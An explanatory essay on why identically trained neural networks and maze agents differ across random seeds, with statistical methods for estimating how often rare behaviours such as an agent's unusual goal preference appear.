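Their agents moved through an 8 by 8 maze towards an object with one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals, then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy further on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total. They later added 190 agents trained with a distracting object in the maze, for the part of the paper that builds a predictive model.

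For testing, the researchers added the colour green and two new shapes. The resulting 24 objects can be paired in 276 ways, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences among objects it had never encountered. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, much as chess ratings rank players from their games. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

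How strongly the agents preferred shape to colour depended on which shape they had trained on. The agent that trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one that trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. When the researchers fitted their predictive model to all 298 agents, the cross had a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus about 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, 1.6. The rule that shape beats colour therefore holds for three of the four training shapes.

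The two-stage agents kept some of what they learned in the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about what was new. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences significantly.

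These results are consistent with the maze study's finding about yellow gems. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use one channel, so their agents never faced the choice between red and green that a yellow goal creates. In the closest earlier experiment, agents trained on a red line, and about half of them followed the line's shape when tested. The match is loose because the yellow line in that test was still visible in the red channel, while a blue cross is not.

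### Repeating a recipe or varying it

The two studies each trained more than 100 agents, but their numbers answer different questions. One way to see this is to write an agent's behaviour, such as its preference for a cross, as a sum of two parts:

y(r, s) = m(r) + e(r, s)

Here r is the recipe, s is the seed, m(r) is the average behaviour over all seeds for that recipe, and e(r, s) is how far this run departs from that average. Repeating one recipe shows how e varies, including its rare extremes. It also gives a good estimate of m for that recipe, but not for any other. Training one agent per recipe gives only the sum of m and e, not their separate values.

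Averaging can reduce the error from seeds. If the seeds' effects are independent, averaging over n agents makes this error √n times smaller than for a single agent. Brown and Young's many related recipes can therefore partly replace extra seeds, depending on how many independent runs enter each average. Their plot of how strongly each feature drives behaviour uses the 12 single-stage agents, so it averages three agents per shape and four per colour. The fit to all 298 agents agrees with the plot, which gives it some support.

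The 96 two-stage agents provide less independent evidence than 96 unrelated agents would, because they all descend from those 12. If one of the 12 were unusual, like Agent-439, its eight descendants could inherit its quirk, since preferences persist from the first stage. The quirk would then look like a lasting effect of the first goal.

Earlier work on image classifiers gives some reason to worry about this. Brown and Young cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that neural networks favour shape over colour. That study borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. The researchers gave a network a picture of an object and two other pictures, one of the same shape in a different colour and one of a different shape in the same colour, and recorded which of the two it matched to the object. The network chose the shape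 match 68% of the time on pictures from psychologists and 97% of the time on photographs the researchers collected themselves.

Ritter and colleagues also trained identical networks from different seeds. The networks classified images almost equally well, but the strength of their shape bias varied greatly between seeds and fluctuated during a single run. If maze agents vary as much, a ranking of shapes based on three agents per shape could be wrong. The finding that agents generally prefer shape is more reliable, because it holds across several shapes.

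The lack of repeats also makes it hard to judge the predictive model. The model receives only the sequence of training goals and simulates how preferences develop, using ten numbers in place of the agent's 4.8 million weights. Its average error is 0.151, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 0 and treating all outcomes as equally likely scores 0.368. Fitting the value of each feature directly to each agent's own choices reduces the error to 0.125. The gap could come from simplifications in the model or from differences between seeds, and it's impossible to tell which with only one agent per recipe. If it comes from seeds, no model that knows only the recipe could close it.

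Statisticians who design experiments have a standard remedy, which is to run exactly the same settings more than once. This gives an estimate of pure error, the variation that remains when nothing has changed. King, Parker and Bzik (2022) explain in *Estimating Pure-Error from Near Replicates in Design of Experiments* that this estimate doesn't depend on any model, and that researchers can use it to test whether a model fits. They also warn that using settings that are only nearly the same can inflate the estimate. In the maze, a red cross and a blue cross are near replicates. Treating the difference between their agents as noise would count a real effect of colour as an effect of the seed.

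Brown and Young's appendices don't report retraining any recipe from a new seed. The closest cases are the eight two-stage agents whose second goal was the same object as their first, but these continued training from an existing agent. Repeating the 12 single-stage recipes once would take 36 million training steps, compared with 324 million for the original 108 agents. For each recipe, half the squared difference between the two agents' results would estimate the variance due to the seed, and averaging over the 12 recipes would give a rough figure for the whole set. This would help with the average effects, but 12 extra runs would almost certainly miss a behaviour as rare as Agent-439's.

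Ramanauskas and Şimşek combined the two designs, with at least 100 agents for each of six recipes. When they changed the background, they could therefore compare whole groups and see that the group's preferences had shifted, whereas single agents on each background could have differed by chance. However, all six recipes used a line as the goal and a gem as the only other shape, so we can't tell from them whether crosses or rings would have changed the balance between shape and colour.

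Agent-1983, which trained on a red line but pursued a blue one, shows why it helps to train many agents from the same recipe. Brown and Young report that training on one feature can make agents value a different one, which they call feature confusion. If Agent-1983 had been the only agent from its recipe, its behaviour would have looked like an example of this effect, and a reader might have concluded that training on red makes agents seek blue. The researchers could see that it was an exception because they had 99 other agents from the same recipe to compare it with.

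## Why identical training produces different agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents by the same recipe, changing only the seed, and one of them, Agent-439, developed an unusual preference for a white gem. Changing the seed can have this effect because training magnifies small differences between runs and because the training task doesn't fully determine an agent's behaviour.

### Where the randomness enters

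The seed first determines the initial weights, which the program usually draws from a bell curve centred on zero.

The order of the data adds more randomness. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, the program shuffles the examples and works through them in small batches. Each batch slightly adjusts the weights left by the previous one, so a different order leads to different weights. Many training procedures also flip or crop pictures at random, or switch off random parts of the network at each step.

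Reinforcement learning also has exploration noise, because the agent picks its moves at random using the network's probabilities. Suppose the network gives a 70% probability to moving up and 30% to moving right. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and moves the agent up if the number is below 0.7. If the number is 0.6999, this agent moves up, but a second agent whose network gives 69.98% to moving up will move right. The two agents are then in different squares, and they learn from different pictures and rewards from then on.

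The last source of variation is the hardware. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and may add their partial results in whatever order they arrive. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the answer. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 when added from the left and 0.6 when added from the right. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured this effect in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, and in one test found a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Setting a seed doesn't control the effect. A programmer can switch it off, but doing so made the library about 15% slower. Otherwise, two runs with the same seed can still produce different networks.

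### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source contributes. For each source, they trained 100 image classifiers, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The classifiers learned from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, and labelled about 90% of the test pictures correctly.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test pictures on which two networks disagreed |
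|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the pictures | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the effects of the four sources were independent and additive, varying all four would give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The measured value is 0.26, barely more than when only one source varies.

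In the one-bit experiment, the researchers changed a single weight in each run by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. In one comparison, the altered and original networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy, but across 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on almost as many pictures as pairs with completely different initial weights. Any change to the weights sets off this growth in differences, so the size of the initial change has little effect on how much the final networks differ.

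The growth depends on the network having more than one layer. When Summers and Dinneen made the same one-bit change in a linear model, which has only one, the final predictions did not change. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. They also found it in a small language model and in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The one-bit change had a weaker effect on MNIST, an easy task with handwritten digits, where networks disagreed on 0.30% of the pictures, compared with 0.56% when all the sources varied.

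### How long a run stays sensitive

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested when small changes during training matter most. They trained a network up to a chosen point, made two copies, and added a small disturbance to the weights of one. They then trained both copies to the end with the same data order and no hardware noise, so any difference between the finished networks came from the disturbance.

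They judged the difference mainly by a loss barrier. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of final weights and L is the loss on the training data, the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [αL(θ) + (1 − α)L(θ′)]

The loss barrier between two networks is how far the loss rises, along a straight line from one set of weights to the other, above the value interpolated between the losses at the two ends. A barrier near zero means that the networks lie in the same valley of the loss, while a high barrier means that training led them to separate valleys.

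At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. After 0.5% of training, the same small disturbances produced much lower barriers. Past the halfway point, a disturbance had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar early phase, in which a disturbance of size 10⁻⁷ led to high barriers and to networks that made different predictions.

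Two networks in separate valleys can still behave the same way, because they can perform the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried to rule this out by rearranging one network's neurons to match the other's. The barriers between the valleys did not fall. They take this as evidence that the networks had learned different functions, but concede that a better matching method might have lowered the barriers. Using a wider, shallower network and increasing the size of the first updates more slowly each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers that arose at the start of training.

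Summers and Dinneen reached an apparently opposite conclusion about timing. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let a seed vary, and the final accuracies were nearly as spread out as if the seed had varied from the beginning. But Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness differ for the rest of training. Accuracy can also vary between networks with no barrier between them. A single rounding error late in training probably has little effect, but a new stream of random numbers can still change the result.

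Neither study used reinforcement learning, where a late disturbance might have a larger effect because it also changes the agent's later training data.

### Several solutions to one training task

Instability matters mainly because different paths through training often end in different behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Ordinary test scores can't distinguish between these models, which may act differently on other kinds of data.

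A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the model scores each object as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for yellow objects and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 for lines and 0 otherwise. Training includes only yellow lines, which should score 1, and objects that are neither yellow nor lines, which should score 0. Any pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits this training data perfectly.

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, both weights receive the same adjustment every time, and the difference between them stays at its random initial value, d. Training therefore ends with

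w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2

A yellow gem now scores (1 + d)/2 and a red line scores (1 − d)/2. If d happens to be positive, the gem scores higher, and if d is negative, the line does. The training error is zero in both cases, and more training on the same data will not change d.

This model is linear, so a tiny change in its initial weights changes its scores only slightly. Underspecification alone lets the seed determine which object scores higher. In a deep network, instability also makes the outcome very hard to predict from the initial weights. The maze agents' training left a similar choice open, between the red and green channels of a yellow goal.

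D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in much larger systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

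They found the same pattern in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten models that differed only in the random weights at the start of fine-tuning, a final stage of training on the specific task. Performance varied more between the models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. For instance, two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type.

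A model can also fail in a new setting because the training data reward the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped it predict the training labels, so ignoring them would have lowered its score, and retraining from another seed should produce the same flaw. With underspecification, a sound solution would have scored just as well, so the flaw varies between seeds. Repeated training can therefore help distinguish these causes. If all 500 runs show a behaviour, the recipe probably favours it, whereas if only some do, this suggests that the recipe allows either outcome.

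### When variation between runs is harmless

Other work on repeated training seems to show that the seed hardly matters, even though test scores vary between runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. With the longest training, the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst, a large difference for CIFAR-10 research.

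Jordan then split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves to check whether the networks that did well on one half were really better and would also do well on the other. The best quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so their high scores had come mostly from luck with particular pictures.

Errors on different pictures were also close to independent. In one pair of pictures, 36.2% of the networks classified one correctly and 60.7% the other. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of networks should have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify picture i, and n the number of pictures. If all errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy across runs is

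(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy on the whole population of similar pictures is about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) supports the finding with 10,000 runs in each of several settings, where the test-set variance was at least 5 times the population variance.

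Jordan's result concerns average accuracy on familiar kinds of data. He names unstable training and a shift between the training and test data as exceptions, and the shift is the case that D'Amour and colleagues studied. The formula shows what changes there. When errors are not independent, the variance gains a second term, the sum of the covariances between all pairs of test items:

(1/n²) [Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + Σ Cov(i, j)]

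If a training recipe produces line-seekers half the time and gem-seekers the other half, half of the agents will reach the line first in any one maze. An agent that chooses the line in one maze chooses it in all of them. So if each agent is tested in 1,000 mazes, the percentage of mazes in which it chooses the line has a standard deviation of 50 points across agents. Testing in more mazes will not reduce this. If each agent's choices in different mazes were independent, the standard deviation would be 1.6 points.

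The ImageNet results fit this account. If errors on the 50,000 test pictures were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across networks would be at most about 0.19 percentage points for ordinary pictures and 0.18 for pixelated ones. The measured values were 0.1 and 2.4. The networks that did badly on pixelated pictures must have made many correlated errors, as they would if they relied on a feature that pixelation destroys.

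If accuracy varies as little as it did in Jordan's experiments, a laboratory that trains several models and keeps the one with the best ordinary test score gains almost no quality. It also has no reason to expect this choice to rule out a model that responds unusually to new situations.

### Outcomes in clusters

Results from different runs often fall into distinct groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to count and to add. In the counting task, the model received two numbers and had to write out every number from one to the other. They trained it on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested it on sequences of 60. For addition, they trained the model on examples with up to 35 digits and tested it on examples with 40. They trained each model size with 250 seeds for counting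 and 200 for addition.

A model can learn the short problems without learning a method that works for longer ones. At many sizes, accuracy across runs was bimodal, with one group of runs solving most of the longer problems and another solving few or none.

This affects how researchers interpret an emergent capability, one that seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. If a share p of runs succeeds at a given size, with average accuracy s among the successful runs and f among the failures, the average over all runs is

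ps + (1 − p)f

Zhao and colleagues found that p and s mostly changed gradually as models grew. Accuracy could still jump between single runs at successive sizes, because one run may fall in the failing group and the next in the successful group. The most common outcome also jumps, roughly when p passes one half. In the counting task, accuracy rose suddenly with size for one seed and almost linearly for another, although all the models had the same training data and settings. Reusing a seed at a different size doesn't preserve anything meaningful about the initial weights, so each point on such a curve is effectively a new draw.

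The share of successful runs can also fall as models grow. Over one range of sizes in the counting task, wider networks did worse on average because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

The one abrupt change in the distribution itself came from adding layers. Single-layer networks never learned to count to the longer length, however wide they were, and successful addition runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. A behaviour missing from 200 small networks may therefore be impossible at that size, so its absence is weak evidence about larger networks.

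Scoring could create false clusters. An answer in these tasks counts as correct only if all of it is right, so a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of 40 digits right would produce a perfect answer only 1.5% of the time, and a model with a 99% chance per digit would do so 67% of the time. To check for this, the researchers replaced accuracy with a loss that varies continuously. For each answer, they took the loss on the token (one piece of the written answer) that the model predicted worst, then averaged over all answers. The addition runs still formed two clusters. In counting, the failing group was more spread out.

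Another of their experiments comes closer to goal misgeneralisation. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, so that "The dog can chase the cats that can't swim" becomes "Can the dog chase the cats that can't swim?" A model could get every training example right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can't swim can run", where only moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct question, "Can the dog that can't swim run?"

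The researchers trained 80 seeds for each combination of model size and training data, then tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers and training data that mostly encouraged the correct rule, most runs scored close to 100%, but some scored close to 0% because they had learned to move the first verb. Three-layer models clustered around 70% and rarely applied either rule consistently. Each six-layer model was more consistent, but the seed could change which rule it followed. Zhao and colleagues also found clusters in partly reinitialised language models.

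Some behaviours split less cleanly. The maze agents' preferences between red and green lines covered most of the scale, and the choice of cut-off matters more for behaviours like this.

### When a capability appears

A run that fails by the end of training may just have been slow to learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved the weights at 154 points in training. The researchers used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, they gave the model a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and checked whether the model's most probable next token was the missing one.

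Among the smaller models, some seeds had not passed this test by the end of training. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million passed, but at widely varying points in training. Larger models acquired the ability earlier on average. Within each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

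The rise coincided with changes in the model's attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens before it, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each. Before the change, the relevant heads spread their weights almost evenly. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy. The model needs both patterns to continue the repeated string.

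To test whether the attention patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved copy that failed and forced up to 16 of its heads to use the attention weights from the next copy, leaving all its other weights unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy could already do much of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

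They confirmed this in an artificial task where they knew the correct pattern. Each output depended on three of 16 input bits, and networks with different seeds learned these dependencies in different orders and at different times. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct bits, the long periods without progress disappeared. Networks with more heads also learned better, perhaps because each head gives the network another independent chance to find a useful pattern. If each of H heads independently had a chance q of finding the pattern, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (1 − q)^H. Each network either finds the pattern or doesn't, but this probability rises smoothly with H, as the success rates reported by Zhao and colleagues mostly did with size. The formula simplifies the real process, since some tasks need several heads to learn different patterns.

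The language models in this study all had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were elementary. When an ability appeared also varied between examples of the same task. The experiments measured when an ability became visible, which may be later than when it became inevitable. To find when it became inevitable, researchers could copy a model at several points in training, continue training each copy with a new seed, and find the earliest point from which all the copies end up with the same behaviour.

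These results also imply that the fraction of runs showing a behaviour depends on training length. If runs don't lose a behaviour once they acquire it, its frequency after t steps is the probability that a run acquires it by step t. A behaviour found in one run out of 500 could remain rare however long training continues, or most runs could develop it with longer training.

### A probability for each behaviour

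A training recipe therefore has a probability distribution over behaviours, and each run draws one agent from it. For a particular behaviour B and recipe r, the quantity to estimate is

p(r) = P(a run of r produces an agent with B)

The probability p(r) is taken over the choice of seed and any hardware noise. A behaviour is rare if p(r) is small, for example 1 in 500. Changing the network size or training length can change p(r).

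A seed number is only a label for one random draw. Training with seed 439 on a different GPU, or without controlling rounding, may produce an ordinary agent instead of another Agent-439. There is also no reason to expect seeds 438 and 440 to produce agents similar to Agent-439, because a good random number generator gives neighbouring seeds unrelated sequences. Researchers can therefore treat runs with different seeds as independent draws.

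## How many runs are needed to estimate a frequency

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents and found one, Agent-439, that preferred the white gem. They describe such outliers as occurring on a scale of 1 in 500, but the true frequency could be quite different. Even if it is exactly 1 in 500, a second laboratory that trained another 512 agents the same way would have a 36% chance of finding no such agent and a 27% chance of finding two or more.

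These figures assume each run is an independent draw that produces the behaviour with probability p. The same assumption gives how many runs are needed to find a behaviour, to estimate how common it is, or to show that one recipe produces it more often than another. Finding it takes the fewest runs.

### The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once

One run lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them shows it is therefore

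1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, (1 − p)^n has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | In 100 runs | In 512 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 1% | 18% | 64% | 1,497 |
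| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 40% | 2,995 |

An experiment with five runs has a 99% chance of missing a behaviour that develops in 1 of every 500 runs. With 512 runs, the chance is still more than a third, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek probably also missed some behaviours about as rare as Agent-439's.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the number of runs is roughly 3/p. A behaviour ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs to find. In the simplified maze, where a run takes 40 GPU-minutes, 1,497 runs would use about 1,000 GPU-hours. In the NAVIX grid world, where Pignatelli and colleagues trained 2,048 agents together, the same number of runs would take less than a minute.

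### What zero sightings rule out

Suppose that a researcher trains 100 agents and none of them shows the behaviour. The true frequency could still be above zero, but a high frequency would make such a clean result unlikely. At p = 10%, for example, 100 clean runs would occur less than once in 30,000 attempts. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

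If none of 100 runs shows a behaviour, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is 2.95%, and the approximation 3/n gives 3%. The behaviour could still appear in about one run in 34.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and doctors use it for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples larger than 30 and credits the formula to Hanley. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it when a particular side effect has not occurred in trials.

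The approximation 3/n is too high for very small samples. With five clean runs, it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(n + 1.7), which also gives 45%. A researcher who wants more confidence can replace 0.05 in the exact formula with a smaller number. At 99% confidence, 100 clean runs give a limit of about 4.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this flexibility for small medical trials.

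The result is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate can be misleading. The drug-safety review mentions that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A similar mistake could occur with trained agents. Suppose one behaviour appears in 10 of 512 runs, and a researcher tests for another in only 100 runs and never sees it. Comparing the 3% limit for the second behaviour with the 2% estimate for the first would make the unseen behaviour look more common than the observed one.

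*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such limits are pessimistic and that combining several makes the result more so. For example, suppose a researcher tests 512 agents for ten different behaviours and finds none of them. The upper limit for each behaviour is about 0.6% of runs. The limit for showing at least one of the ten is also about 0.6%, because none of the 512 agents did, but adding the ten separate limits would give 6%.

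The rule can also help with planning. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, a laboratory needs about 3,000 runs without the behaviour. Even if the true frequency is only 1 in 10,000, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 3,000 runs will show it, and the laboratory will fall short. A plan that allows for one sighting needs about 4,700 runs to support the same claim.

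### An interval around one sighting

One sighting in 512 runs gives an estimate of 1/512, or about 0.2%. A 95% confidence interval adds a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would cover the true frequency in 95% of repeated studies. The method most people learn first relies on a normal approximation. It takes the observed share p̂ and goes about two standard errors to each side:

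p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For one sighting in 512, the formula gives −0.19% to 0.58%. A frequency can't be negative, and the upper end is also too low. The formula assumes that estimates from repeated studies would form a symmetrical bell curve around the true value. For rare behaviours, the counts would mostly be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and because they can't go below zero, their distribution is lopsided.

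The problem is worse when no run shows the behaviour, because p̂ = 0 makes the standard error zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. If the true frequency is 1 in 500, this happens in 36% of studies with 512 runs, so the nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 64% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. The chance of exactly k sightings in n runs is

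C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which seeing k or more would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the value at which seeing k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For one sighting in 512, the two ends solve

1 − (1 − p)^512 = 0.025 and (1 − p)^512 + 512p(1 − p)^511 = 0.025

The solutions are about 0.005% and 1.08%, so the interval runs from roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92. Agent-439's preference could plausibly occur in one run out of a hundred, or so rarely that most laboratories would never see it even if they trained thousands of agents.

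The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

This fixes the worst problems, since the interval never goes below zero and doesn't collapse after a clean result.

| Method (95%, two-sided) | No sightings in 512 | One sighting in 512 |
|---|---|---|
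| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.19% to 0.58% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.74% | 0.03% to 1.10% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.72% | 0.005% to 1.08% |

When no run shows the behaviour, the upper limits are higher than the rule of three's 0.59% because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, rather than 5% at the upper end alone.

For one sighting in 512 runs, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals have nearly the same upper end, but their lower ends differ by a factor of seven. If the true frequency is 1 in 3,000, there is a 16% chance of at least one sighting in 512 runs, and the Wilson interval then starts above the true value. It therefore contains the true value 84% of the time instead of 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval always contains it at least 95% of the time, though it is often wider than necessary. It is the safer choice for a single sighting, especially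 for claims that a behaviour is not extremely rare. For common behaviours, such as a preference that half the agents share, the choice of method hardly matters.

### More sightings, smaller errors

The standard error of an estimated frequency, divided by the frequency itself, is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Here np is the expected number of sightings. The relative error in estimating a rare frequency therefore depends almost entirely on how many times researchers have seen the behaviour. Halving the error takes four times as many sightings, and so four times as many runs. The table shows this for a behaviour seen in 1 of every 500 runs.

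| Sightings | Runs | Relative standard error | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100% | 0.005% to 1.11% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 50% | 0.05% to 0.51% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 32% | 0.10% to 0.37% |
| 25 | 12,500 | 20% | 0.13% to 0.30% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.16% to 0.24% |

The first few extra sightings help the most. The top of the interval is about 220 times the bottom with one sighting, and nine times the bottom with four. Going from one expected sighting to four would take 1,500 more maze runs, or another 1,000 GPU-hours. An estimate accurate to 10% would take about 33,000 GPU-hours in total, which is more than the original maze experiment would need for 512 runs.

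A common behaviour is much easier to measure. If half the agents choose the line, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points, or a relative error of 10%. The 100-agent groups were large enough to show a roughly even split between two goals, but too small to estimate precisely how often agents like Agent-1983, the only one of its kind in its group, arise.

### What a prior changes

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about p before seeing the runs. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They act like imaginary earlier runs, a with the behaviour and b without it. After k sightings in n real runs, the updated distribution has parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its mean is

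(a + k)/(a + b + n)

This mean is also the probability that the next run will show the behaviour. A uniform prior, which treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely, has a = b = 1. If one run in 512 shows the behaviour, the mean is then 2/514, or 1 in 257, about twice the observed frequency. With the Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), another common default, the mean is 1 in 342.

A researcher who expects oddities of this kind to be very rare could use a = 1 and b = 9,999, which has a mean of 1 in 10,000. The same sighting then gives an estimate of about 1 in 5,300. After 100 sightings in 51,200 runs, the uniform prior would give 1 in 507 and this sceptical prior 1 in 606. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the prior after one sighting, but much less after a hundred.

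The choice of prior also matters when no run shows the behaviour. After 100 such runs, the uniform prior puts 95% of the probability below 2.9%, close to the 3% given by the rule of three, but the Jeffreys prior puts it below 1.9%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to default priors partly because they can give conflicting limits like these. It recommends priors that use all the available information, and it argues that deliberately cautious limits may harm later predictions and decisions.

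For maze agents, that information could come from earlier groups trained with similar recipes. Those groups should count less than new runs, because changing only the background shifted the agents' preferences. A reasonable compromise is to report the raw count and the exact interval with any Bayesian estimate, so readers with a different prior can redo the calculation.

### Comparing two recipes

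A laboratory may want to know whether a change to training makes a behaviour less common. Suppose the behaviour appears in 2% of runs before the change and 1% after it. With 100 runs of each, the expected counts are two and one, but chance could easily produce more cases after the change than before it.

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. The usual planning target is 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the recipes are the same. For two frequencies p₁ and p₂, the number of runs for each recipe is approximately

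n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. To tell 2% from 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 runs per recipe, which would take about 3,100 GPU-hours for both recipes in the simplified maze. When one rare frequency is twice the other, the formula reduces to about 23.5/p, where p is the lower frequency. This is nearly eight times as many runs per recipe as it takes to see the behaviour once at the lower frequency. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% therefore takes about 23,500 runs per recipe, while telling 50% from 10% takes only about 20.

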